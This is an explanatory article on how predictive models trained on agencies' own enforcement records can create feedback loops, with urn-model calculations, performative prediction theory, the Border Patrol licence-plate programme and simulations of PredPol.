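# Feedback loops when government agencies train models on their own enforcement records

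## How enforcement records are made and how a model can shape them

Police forces, tax offices, border agencies and safety inspectorates keep records of the people and places they examine, and some now use statistical models built from those records to decide whom to examine next. When staff act on a model's output, they find more offences in the places it ranked highly, partly because they spend more time there. They record those offences, and if the agency trains the next version of the model on the updated records, the earlier output has shaped the new training data. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop. The worry is that it can keep an agency's attention on one district or group regardless of what the people there do.

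Much of the research concerns predictive policing, the use of past crime data to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) treats it as one instance of a wider problem in which each decision determines what the decision-maker can learn afterwards. The same problem affects hiring, lending, college admissions and parole. Many government systems might raise it too. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 238 uses of AI for 2025, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Customs and Border Protection (CBP) accounted for 49 of the 86 and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for 29. Many of these are face-matching tools with no obvious feedback loop, so the count is only a loose guide to how often the problem arises.

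### From an event to an entry in a database

Suppose a man drives through a town with cocaine under his seat. If nobody notices, the police never record the offence. If his sister phones the police, the offence becomes a *reported incident*, one an agency records because a member of the public told it. If an officer pulls him over on a hunch and searches the car, the offence becomes a *discovered incident*, one an agency records because it chose to look there.

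An *enforcement record* is whatever an agency writes down when it stops, inspects, audits, arrests or investigates, including free text. A parking ticket with the warden's note about a blocked driveway is one example. What goes into the database depends on officers' choices as well as what they find. An officer who finds a bag of drugs on a man may confiscate it and write nothing, or arrest him and file a report. Whoever files the report picks a category, such as possession or intent to supply, and describes what happened.

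Enforcement records are often written in a hurry. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) studied 2,977 incident logs from a British police force. Control-room operators and officers type such logs in their own shorthand while events unfold, and several people may add overlapping updates to the same incident. The accompanying coded fields are incomplete, and recording practice varies between forces and over time. A rise in recorded drug offences can therefore come from a change in patrols, recording practice or drug use, and an analyst cannot tell which from the count alone.

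Incidents reported by residents depend less on the agency's choices, since people can phone from streets where no officer has been, but they are still not a neutral measure of crime. Kristian Lum, a statistician writing for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, pointed out in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the documentation of crime varies across a city with the level of community reporting as well as with police attention.

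Enforcement records also lack outcomes for the cases the agency chose not to examine, a problem known as *selective labels*. A tax office knows whether a return was honest only if an auditor checked it. Ensign and colleagues observed that a hiring model likewise receives results only for the applicants the firm hired, and that only released prisoners can show whether they reoffend. In a spreadsheet with a single column for "fraud found", an unaudited return may carry the same zero as one that passed an audit, so the absence of a finding can be mistaken for evidence of innocence.

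### Training, retraining and fine-tuning

*Training* means adjusting the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The examples for a patrol model might be five years of incidents, sorted by street and hour. *Retraining* repeats this process with newer records. The parameters stay fixed between training runs, however many predictions the model makes.

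A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as an agency's own case notes. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning for policing as rare and expect most police tools to be built on general commercial LLMs.

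Relins and Birks provide one of the few worked cases. They used GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, to label Boston police reports for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. They then fine-tuned a smaller model on the resulting 10,000 examples and ran it on the British logs. After human review and statistical correction, they estimated that about one incident in five involved signs of mental ill health. Before correction, the model had assigned all four labels more often than the human reviewers thought right, and its errors on individual cases remained frequent and hard to predict. The study estimated prevalence and was not used to direct patrols. If a police force had saved the raw labels as fact, however, its records would have overstated all four problems, and so would the training data for any later model built on those records.

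LLMs are attractive because they can work with free text, which older models could use only after someone had turned it into columns. HRDAG's *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* (2025) describes a database of millions of documents released by hundreds of California agencies. The team used LLMs to extract key facts and then, with continuous manual supervision, grouped the documents into cases. An LLM can also write the text of a record, including the first draft of a police report, so it can affect the data as they are created.

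### The loop in four steps

The cycle has the same outline whether the model ranks street corners, tax returns or case files:

1. The agency collects enforcement records.
2. It trains a model on them.
3. Staff use the model's output to decide where to look, whom to stop or which file to open.
4. They write down what they find, and so create new records.

A loop can exist only if step 4 leads back to step 1, with the new records entering the training data of the model or its successor. A model that is trained once and never updated can repeat an old bias for years, but it cannot compound that bias through training. The loop also requires a link between steps 3 and 4. If officers ignore the output, or if all the training data come from phone calls that patrols do not affect, the model's output does not change its future data. The loop therefore depends on *model-influenced records*, which are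 records whose existence, label or wording a model helped to determine.

This test is harder to apply to software that looks up records. Calder and colleagues describe retrieval-augmented generation, in which an LLM retrieves documents from a store and can use new content without retraining. A model frozen in 2025 could therefore retrieve a 2026 stop report that resulted from its own advice. Its answers could change with every new file even though its parameters stayed the same. That falls outside the definition of a feedback loop used here, which concerns training data, but the practical effect may be similar. Anyone examining such a system needs to know which records it retrieves in daily use as well as which ones it was trained on.

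### Inherited bias, stable loops and runaway loops

An invented example helps distinguish three situations that people often confuse. Two districts, North and South, have the same level of crime, and a patrol in either has a one-in-ten chance of coming across an offence. For historical reasons, the agency sends 80 of its 100 weekly patrols to North and the rest to South, so it writes an average of eight records a week in North and two in South.

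A model trained on that week's records will recommend sending 80 per cent of patrols to North, although the districts do not differ. This is *inherited bias*. Without retraining, the recommendation stays at 80 per cent.

Suppose the agency now retrains every week on the previous week's records and sends all its patrols to the district with more records. After one round, all 100 patrols are in North, where they produce ten records, and South produces none. Later weeks cannot correct the mistake because nobody is in South to find anything. This is the crudest form of a *runaway feedback loop*, which moves nearly all attention to one place or group, out of proportion to the true rates. Dividing patrols in proportion to the records is less drastic but does not guarantee that the loop is avoided. Ensign and colleagues used a model of coloured balls drawn from an urn to prove that discovered incidents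 alone can push the allocation to one extreme under this rule, even when the true rates differ only slightly.

Calls from the public can produce a *stable loop*, in which patrols still affect the data but the division of patrols settles short of the extreme. Suppose that residents of each district report ten offences a week, and that the agency divides patrols in proportion to all the previous week's records. Adding these reports to the 8 offences recorded by patrols in North and the 2 in South gives North 18 records and South 12, so North's share of patrols falls from 80 to 60 per cent. A week later it is about 53 per cent, and it keeps approaching half. The division that results may still not match the distribution of crime. If South had twice as many offences as North, both per patrol and in residents' calls, a division in proportion to crime would give North a third of the patrols, but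 this procedure would leave it with about 27 per cent.

Lum's view is more pessimistic than the result of this arithmetic. Lum argues that machine learning at best leaves the bias in police data unchanged and at worst makes both the data and the policing increasingly biased, and that even representative data become unrepresentative once the algorithm directs patrols. The two differ mainly because the example assumes that telephone calls match the true number of offences exactly, and Lum doubts that any such source exists in police data. How far a real system can correct itself depends a good deal on how closely the public's reports match the true number of offences.

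### The Border Patrol's licence-plate programme

A current American programme shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a feedback loop exists. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the US Border Patrol, part of CBP, monitors millions of drivers nationwide. Roadside cameras read licence plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose origin, destination or route looks unusual. Border Patrol agents may then tip off local police, who stop the car for something minor, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener, and question the driver. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because the traffic offence conceals the tip.

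The records can also conceal the real reason for a stop. In 2022 sheriff's deputies in Bexar County, Texas, stopped Alek Schott at the Border Patrol's request after he made an overnight trip from Houston to a town near the border. They held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. The stated reason for the stop was that he had drifted over a lane line. In an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) article, *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, Stanley (2026) reports that dashcam footage contradicted this, as the deputy later admitted. In September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. The verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation never occurred and that the stop followed from a county policy or custom, according to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman,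 2026).

The same deputy testified that in his reports on whisper stops he typically writes "subsequent to prior knowledge", which acknowledges a tip without revealing much about it. Someone training a model on such reports could not tell whether an algorithm had flagged a driver or an officer had noticed the driver on the road. The missing information is the record's *provenance*, the logged history of who or what selected the case, labelled it and wrote its text.

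Evidence on the programme's accuracy is thin and contradictory. A former agent told Tau and Burke that in California it found contraband 85 per cent of the time, once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's car said afterwards that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". None of these statements covers drivers who were not stopped, so the problem of selective labels would remain even if the statements agreed.

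Old records can also help produce new ones. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that Border Patrol units use financial and other data to send tips to local police. Before one of the resulting stops, in Montana that May, an analyst reviewed the financial activity and previous arrest of the driver, Kyle Olson, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. Police gave an obstructed licence plate as the reason for the stop and later charged Olson with driving under the influence, according to The New Republic. The earlier arrest was thus part of the background to a stop that led to a new charge, but a human analyst did the review, and the case does not show that anyone trained a model on either record.

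Public reports do not show whether the Border Patrol retrains its licence-plate algorithm on the results of its own stops. Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. If agents wrote its rules by hand and never revised them, the programme may carry inherited bias without any training loop. It probably inherits some bias, because Biometric Update's *Border Patrol’s monitoring of US drivers raises privacy concerns* lists repeated appearances in known smuggling corridors as a sign of suspicion, and agents presumably know these corridors partly from earlier seizures there. If software or agents do adjust the rules based on the outcomes of stops, then the results of step 4 feed back into the algorithm.

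The commercial LLMs that help ICE review and categorise incoming tips were not trained on agency data, according to a DHS inventory that FedScoop reported on in January 2026. But the categories they assign could still end up in files that ICE later uses to train another model.

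## Calculating whether a loop will run away

In simple cases, a short calculation shows whether a loop will settle or run away. The standard version uses Ensign and colleagues' urn, mentioned earlier, which represents an agency's database.

### The urn

A police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every recorded incident in B. Each morning the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds an offence, the force adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

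Ensign and colleagues judge the outcome by whether each area's share of patrols matches its share of crime, so an area with 60 per cent of the crime should get 60 per cent of the patrols. A police chief might reasonably want something else, such as more patrols where offences are more serious, but this goal provides a fixed standard for measuring error.

A *replacement matrix* sets out how many balls the force adds, on average, after each kind of visit:

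| | Red balls added | Black balls added |
|---|---|---|
| Officer visits A | a | b |
| Officer visits B | c | d |

If only patrols create records, b and c are zero, because a visit to one area produces no records in the other. If patrols find an offence on one in ten visits to A, a is 0.1.

Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, proved where the share of red balls ends up. Call that share x. The officer visits A with probability x, which adds a red balls out of a + b, and visits B with probability 1 − x, which adds c red balls out of c + d. Apart from a factor that shrinks as the urn fills, the expected daily change in x is

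f(x) = x[a − (a + b)x] + (1 − x)[c − (c + d)x]

which multiplies out to

f(x) = (c + d − a − b)x² + (a − 2c − d)x + c.

The red share tends to rise where f(x) is positive and fall where it is negative. Each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills, so the random fluctuations die away and the share settles at a value where f(x) is zero. If there are two such values between 0 and 1, it settles at the one where f changes from positive to negative, because small departures from that value tend to reverse themselves. The starting balls don't affect where the share settles unless a equals d and both b and c are zero.

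Renlund's theorem assumes that every visit adds a fixed number of balls, but a real patrol finds something only on some days. For an urn filled by patrols alone, Ensign and colleagues solve this by ignoring days when the officer finds nothing. On the remaining days, the chance that the new ball is red is the same as in an urn with fixed additions, so the limit is the same too.

### Equal crime rates

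The exception is when the two areas have the same crime rate and only patrols create records. Then f(x) is zero for every x, so the share of patrols has no tendency to move towards half or any other value. The share still settles, but at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, one of a family of probability curves between 0 and 1. The curve's shape here depends only on how many red and black balls the urn held at the start.

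With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share is equally likely. With 8 red and 2 black, the same split as the week's records from North and South in the earlier example, the final share of red averages 80 per cent, and black has only about a one-in-fifty chance of ending up in the majority. With 80 red and 20 black, the average is still 80 per cent, but the standard deviation falls from about 12 percentage points to 4, so a longer biased history fixes the outcome more firmly. On average, the loop neither worsens nor corrects the original imbalance, however many offences the officer records.

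### Ten per cent against eleven

Suppose now that a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of turning up an offence and a visit to B an 11 per cent chance. The formula becomes

f(x) = −0.01x(1 − x)

which is negative everywhere between 0 and 1. The red share falls to zero, and in the long run the officer goes only to B. A division in proportion to crime would give B about 52 per cent of patrols. The starting records do not matter here. Even an urn that began with a thousand red balls and one black one would end up almost entirely black.

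This result holds in the long run, which can be too long for the result to serve as a forecast. A theorem in Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007) gives the speed for the same kind of urn. The number of balls of the winning colour grows in proportion to the number of the losing colour raised to a power, and that power is the ratio of the two rates, here 1.1. The constant of proportionality varies from run to run. If it is one, B has about 2,000 records, or two-thirds of the total, by the time A has 1,000. B would reach 90 per cent only when A had about 3.5 billion records, more than any police force will ever collect. With the same constant but rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the power is 2, and B has 99 per cent of the records by the time A has 100.

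With crime rates of 10 and 11, the loop is slow because the urn keeps every ball, so each new record changes the proportions less than the one before. This slowing does not occur if an agency retrains only on last week's records. If it makes enough patrols for chance to average out, the odds in favour of B grow by a tenth at each retraining, and B's share of patrols rises from 50 per cent to over 90 per cent after 24 rounds. The length of the training window can therefore matter more than the difference in crime.

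Ensign and colleagues also tried a version in between, in which each ball has a fixed chance of disappearing every round. They know of no theorem that gives its limit. But once an area's last ball has gone, the officer never returns, and if balls disappear quickly enough, this can happen by chance even when the crime rates are equal.

### Adding residents' reports

Reports from residents arrive from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Let w be the weight the model gives to reported incidents and 1 − w the weight it gives to discovered ones. Let p and q be the true crime rates in A and B, and assume for now that patrols and residents both record crime at exactly those rates. A visit to A then adds p red balls on average, because (1 − w)p come from the patrol and wp from residents, together with wq black balls. A visit to B adds wp red balls and q black ones. The share of patrols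 in A settles at the solution of

(1 − w)(q − p)x² + [(1 − w)(p − q) − w(p + q)]x + wp = 0

that lies between 0 and 1.

Take true rates of 0.6 and 0.4, so that A should get 60 per cent of patrols. At equal weights the equation is

−0.1x² − 0.4x + 0.3 = 0

or x² + 4x − 3 = 0. The solution is √7 − 2, which is about 0.646. The same calculation at other weights gives:

| Weight on reported incidents | Long-run share of patrols in A |
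|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 64.6% |
| 25% | 72.1% |
| 10% | 84.1% |
| 0% | 100% |

Resident reports greatly reduce the error, but some remains if discovered incidents carry any weight. The weights also differ from shares of the database. At equal weights, about two-thirds of the new balls come from residents, because residents report from both areas every day while the officer covers only one. When reports have a 10 per cent weight, about a sixth do. An agency whose records are mostly calls from the public could still send somewhat too many patrols to the busier area.

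The size of the error depends on the gap in crime rates as well as on the weights. If the rates are equal, any weight on accurate reports leads to an even split of patrols, regardless of the old records. At equal weights, true rates of 0.7 and 0.3 give area A 77 per cent of patrols, seven points too many, while rates of 0.9 and 0.1 give it 94 per cent, four points too many. Ensign and colleagues also found that the urn model is nearly correct when almost all the crime is in one area. The excess is largest for gaps between these extremes, which are fairly common.

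Anyone repeating the calculation should solve the quadratic rather than rely on the approximation at the end of Ensign and colleagues' derivation. The approximation leaves out a term about as large as the correction it keeps. At equal weights it gives 75 per cent, where the exact answer is 64.6 per cent, and at a 10 per cent weight it gives an impossible share of minus 75 per cent. Their exact formula has a minus sign before the square root, which is correct only if patrols find more in B. Here they find more in A, so the sign must be plus.

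### What the urn takes for granted

In the urn model, patrols do not deter crime. If they do in practice, the officer finds less crime in an area the more often he goes there, which counteracts the runaway. Suppose that the chance of finding an offence falls steadily as an area's share of patrols rises, and would be halved if the area received every patrol. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent before any patrols, B's share would settle at about 57 per cent instead of 100. Deterrence can cause a different problem when the data arrive late. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) simulates police who respond to delayed crime data. They suppress one hotspot but arrive too late to stop burglaries from re-emerging elsewhere, and the crime level keeps oscillating.

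It also assumes that the force keeps only a count of incidents. A force that also logged every visit could divide finds by visits and compare 10 finds per hundred visits with 11, however it had divided its patrols. The estimate for a rarely visited area would be rough, and an area with no visits would have no estimate, but more visits would no longer push an area's estimate upwards. Ensign and colleagues' remedy also corrects for uneven patrols, by discarding some of the records from the area with more patrols.

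The assumption that reports match the true crime rate is the most doubtful of the three, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against it. Suppose crime is equal in the two areas and patrols find it equally often, but residents report at a rate of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. Then A gets 60 per cent of patrols, however small the weight on reports. Errors can also offset each other. If the true rates are 0.6 and 0.4 but residents of both areas report at 0.5, equal weights give A about 55 per cent of patrols, which is too low, even though the loop itself pushes A's share up. A police force could not tell from its own records which error was larger.

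Finally, the urn model allocates patrols in proportion to past records. A police force that favours the area with more records more strongly than this can produce a runaway between areas with identical crime. Pemantle's survey includes an urn in which the majority colour among three draws decides which ball to add. Under that rule, an area with 60 per cent of the records gets about 65 per cent of the visits, and one colour is certain to take over the urn, though which one depends on the early draws. Many real deployment rules, such as sending every spare car to the day's top-ranked blocks, favour high-record areas even more strongly.

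### Performative prediction

The urn model suits a police force that counts incidents by place. A more general theory covers any model whose use changes the data, including one that scores people or tax returns. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. Crime forecasts are among their examples, since they affect where police go and so may deter crime.

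Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results when an agency acts on that model. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on D(θ). A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to D(θ), so that retraining on those data returns the same model.

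Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In one version, the coin comes up heads 60 per cent of the time when some visible feature is present, and every point by which the model's forecast exceeds 50 raises the real chance by a further 0.3 points. When the feature is absent, the same rules apply to tails. A model that starts with a forecast of 50 per cent forecasts 60 after the first retraining, then 63, then 63.9, and settles at about 64.3. That forecast matches the real rate exactly, though the forecast itself caused about four points of that rate. The optimal model, which has the lowest average squared error in use, would forecast 75 per cent and bring about a real rate of 67.5. Its forecast is further from the real rate, but its average error is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An agency that chose whichever model made the smallest errors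 in use could thus choose one that pushes outcomes towards extremes.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. It uses three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by a given amount.
- The *strong convexity* γ is a minimum curvature of the loss, which ensures that one model clearly fits best.
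- The *smoothness* β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change.

Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β, which roughly means that the model has only a weak effect on the data. Above that limit, it may not converge. In one example, any forecast of one half or more makes the event impossible and any lower forecast makes it certain, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A burglary forecast that always drew enough patrols to prevent the burglary would behave much the same way.

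A stable point can still be unsafe for an agency. A finished runaway is itself a stable point, since retraining on last week's discovered incidents produces the same division of patrols. When crime rates are equal, every possible division of patrols is stable. The theorem's conditions guarantee a single stable point, so they cannot hold in this case. The theory also assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use. That fits an agency with a short training window better than one that, like the urn, keeps all its old records.

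*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), a newer paper, gives conditions under which retraining recovers useful information despite strong feedback. It considers outcomes that depend partly on the model's predictions and partly on a *stable signal* that the model does not affect. Suppose the average outcome is αs + βm, where s is the signal, m is the current prediction, and α and β are their strengths. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions replaces m with (αs + βm)/(1 + δ). If β is positive, this converges whenever δ is greater than β − 1, and the limit is proportional to s. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90 per cent on where a platform displays an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality. Repeated retraining eventually ranks the items by quality, although the predicted numbers may be wrong.

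Accurate reports from the public might serve as the stable signal in policing, but two of Hardt's conditions are hard for an enforcement agency to meet. First, every kind of case has to keep appearing in the data, and an area that police no longer patrol yields no discovered incidents. Second, feedback must be equally strong everywhere to preserve the ranking. If two areas have signals of 0.5 and 0.4, feedback strengths of 0.1 and 0.5, and no penalty, Hardt's formula for uneven feedback gives limits of about 0.56 and 0.80, so the area with less underlying crime ranks higher.

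### When biased searches lower a group's score

Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on police searches can give too low a score to a group the police search too often. In their setup, an officer searches a pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband seems high enough, and a biased officer sets a lower threshold for African Americans. The officer can see things that never reach the database, such as how the person behaves. A data scientist then trains a model only on the people whom officers searched.

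In an invented example, a fifth of the people in each of two groups look nervous and have a 50 per cent chance of carrying contraband, while the rest look calm and have a 5 per cent chance. The true rate is therefore 14 per cent in both groups. Officers search only the nervous members of the first group but everyone in the second. The database does not record nervousness, so the model learns a rate of 50 per cent for the first group and 14 per cent for the second. The officers' bias against the second group has given it the lower score.

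Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. They prove that as officers become more biased against a group, the predicted risk for that group falls or stays the same. The theorem requires selective labels, officers who apply a lower bar to one group, and useful information that officers have but the database lacks. It also requires honest outcomes, so it no longer applies if officers plant evidence on one group or overlook evidence in another.

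The reversal disappears if the data scientist uses a different label. If the training data include everyone and count people who weren't searched as carrying nothing, the selectively searched group in the example scores 10 per cent and the other group 14, so the model inherits the officers' bias. If the model instead predicts whether an officer will search someone, the scores are 20 and 100 per cent. A model trained on the earlier spreadsheet also inherits bias, because the spreadsheet records a zero for both unaudited and honest tax returns. The same happens with the urn, because a day without a patrol adds no ball, just like a day on which a patrol found nothing.

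Rambachan and Roth checked this on New York's stop-and-frisk records for 2008 to 2013, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. They took stops that had led to a search and hid some of the results, as if those searches had never happened, to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. They used officers' stated reasons for a stop as a proxy for the information missing from the database. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, a model trained only on the searches that remained visible placed fewer of them in the top half of predicted risk. Models trained on either of the other two labels placed more of them there. The exercise supports the mathematics, but it covers only people the police had searched, so it is weaker evidence about pedestrians in general.

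Removing race from the model makes the direction harder to predict. If other fields, such as address, predict a person's race almost perfectly, the reversal remains. If they predict it only in part, Rambachan and Roth show that the gap between the groups can move either way. They also assume that officers judge risk correctly, or with only random errors, and apply a lower threshold to one group. The result might differ if officers act on a false stereotype.

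Their analysis covers a single round of training, so it does not show what a loop would do next. Suppose the agency in the invented example stops using officers' judgement and searches everyone whose score is above 20 per cent. It would search everyone in the first group, find contraband on 14 per cent of them, and lower their score to match at the next retraining. The loop corrects an estimate that is too high because the resulting searches reveal the error. If an estimate is too low, however, the agency makes no searches and never collects the data that would correct it.

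## What simulations and field studies of predictive policing found

The calculations so far show what a loop would do under stated assumptions. Most research on whether real police data and patrols meet those assumptions concerns one product, made by the American company PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Its software divides a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and selects the ones officers should patrol on each shift. Some researchers have run the algorithm with simulated patrols, and others have studied what happened after real officers received its maps.

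The company's founders published an early version of the algorithm. It forecasts the rate of crime in a square at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over the earlier crimes recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast, and the rise fades at a speed set by ω. If ω is 0.1 per day, the rise halves in about a week. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime leads to in the model. Seismologists use the same kind of formula for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The crime model has no term for patrols, so a crime that an officer happened to see counts as much as one that a resident phoned in.

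### Where the predictions fall

In a 2016 magazine article, Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac applied this formula to drug offences in Oakland, California. Lum summarised the article in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), and Isaac's dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), also describes the method and results. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac applied rates from a 2011 national health survey to a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that resembles the real one. This gave them an estimated number of drug users in each 150-metre square.

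The estimated drug users lived throughout the city at fairly even rates, but the police records were concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, two poorer and mostly non-white neighbourhoods. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard had 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records, it mostly flagged the places where those records were already concentrated. The resulting patrols would have reached Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and residents of other groups at about one and a half times the White rate.

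That result shows inherited bias rather than feedback, and the estimated size of the bias depends on the accuracy of the map of drug users. Critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home. In answers that HRDAG published, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. This is reasonable, but a map built from survey rates and home addresses would still miss a street market that drew buyers from across the city.

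A team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated in 2018 that the software would have sent two to four times as much patrol to Latino residents of Indianapolis as to White residents, and 1.5 to 2.5 times as much to Black residents. The team also found a way to narrow the gap, though it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt the change. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told reporters that it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

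Reporters at The Markup (2021), a news organisation, studied predictions that PredPol had delivered and left on an unsecured server. After removing doubtful entries, they had more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 American police and sheriff's departments between February 2018 and January 2021. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in 27 they had a larger share of low-income households. The least-targeted neighbourhoods were whiter than average in 28.

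The pattern is widespread but often mild. Across the 38 jurisdictions, the number of predictions in a neighbourhood had a median correlation of 0.16 with its Black population and −0.26 with its White population. These figures may understate the targeting, because the reporters used Census areas much larger than PredPol's squares. In the few areas where they could compare individual blocks, the most-targeted block usually had more Black or Latino residents than its neighbours.

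MacDonald's explanation was that residents of the heavily targeted areas reported more crime. The predictions alone are not enough to tell whether he was right. The Markup also compared predictions across places, not over time, so its analysis shows that the real predictions were lopsided, like the simulated ones for Oakland, but not whether they became more so as the software received new data.

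### Loops in simulated cities

Lum and Isaac examined feedback in a second simulation. They gave each square that the algorithm targeted an extra 20 per cent chance that police would discover additional crimes there that day, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted squares then rose steadily relative to the rest of the city. Lum correctly points out that this finding does not depend on the map of drug users, but it does depend on the assumption that patrols add records and never prevent a crime. The simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra discoveries, but it cannot show how many extra discoveries real patrols make.

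*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that isolated the effect of feedback. Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm on invented crimes scattered at random over a map and sent police to the ten top-ranked areas each day. Within 48 days, clear hot spots had appeared where none existed. When they stopped the patrols from affecting the data, no hot spots formed.

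The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) varied more of the assumptions in *Bias in Algorithms* (2022). Its first simulation had two districts with the same true crime rate and no reports from residents. One district started with 20 per cent of the patrols and the other with 80. When the simulated force divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed the same, much as the urn model predicts. FRA then replaced this rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method that estimates the most probable answer from how often each feature accompanied each answer in the training data. After about 40 weeks, every patrol was going to the same district.

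This also happened when the districts had equal crime and started with equal patrols. In ten such runs, naive Bayes eventually sent all the patrols to the first district five times and to the second five times. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. Logistic regression, another standard method, had the same effect.

FRA attributes this to machine-learning models exaggerating chance differences in the data. That is plausible, but the effect does not require machine learning. The urn calculations showed that any rule that favours the leading area by more than its share of the records can produce it.

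Reports from residents usually helped in FRA's simulation if residents of both districts were equally likely to report a crime. When residents of one district were more than twice as likely to report as those of the other, and true crime was nearly equal, the district with slightly less crime could end up with most of the patrols.

FRA's second simulation used an earthquake-style model like PredPol's on a grid of 25 neighbourhoods. True crime was equal everywhere, but the historical records showed 50 per cent more crime in five neighbourhoods. After a simulated year, the forecasts had risen for those five and fallen for the other twenty. They then stayed roughly constant for the second year. FRA also tried historical records that matched true crime exactly, and the model still came to overestimate crime in the areas that started highest, consistent with Lum's argument that accurate initial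 data are no protection.

The simulations used an artificial city. FRA assumed that a police visit makes officers five times as likely to detect a crime, that patrols have no effect on true crime, and that no commander questions the output, though it acknowledges that people would intervene in practice. These simplifications make the simulations useful for identifying which conditions matter, but much less useful for predicting how long a takeover would last or how complete it would be in a real police force.

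Semsar and colleagues made their simulation more realistic by using crimes recorded in Baltimore. Unlike the earlier simulations, theirs also compared PredPol with what police would do without it. The usual alternative is hot spots policing, in which analysts map recent crimes and send officers to the densest clusters. Semsar and colleagues represented this with a standard density-mapping method, using a month of crime data in one version and at least a year of data in another.

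The simulations covered 300 days from 1 January 2019, with 20 runs in each of eight settings. The settings varied in whether there were 40 or 400 officers, whether residents reported crimes, and whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers would detect 75 per cent of crimes and three about 88 per cent. In the settings with reports, residents reported 40 per cent of crimes to the police. All crimes that officers detected or residents reported went into the data used to allocate officers the next day.

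On average over the 300 days, PredPol did better than either version of hot spots policing. Police detected the largest share of crimes with PredPol in seven of the eight settings. PredPol also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by the average share of officers, and in six when measured by officers relative to crime. The trends during the simulation were less favourable to PredPol. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each kind of inequality grew.

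| Inequality that grew over 300 days | PredPol | Hot spots, one month of data | Hot spots, longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in average share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Inequality also grew fastest under PredPol on most measures, although on the average share of officers it usually grew fastest under the one-month version of hot spots policing. By the last day, the version with the longer history was detecting the most crime in six settings. A city that tried PredPol for a few months might therefore conclude that it was fairer, then see a different ranking after several years. Semsar and colleagues raise this possibility but did not run the simulation long enough to confirm it.

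The direction of the bias depended on the data. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol's predictions shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time. With all crimes, they shifted towards White ones in most settings, and the areas that most often received more police than their share of crime included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations. Given this variation, the Oakland result cannot be assumed to hold for another city or another list of offences.

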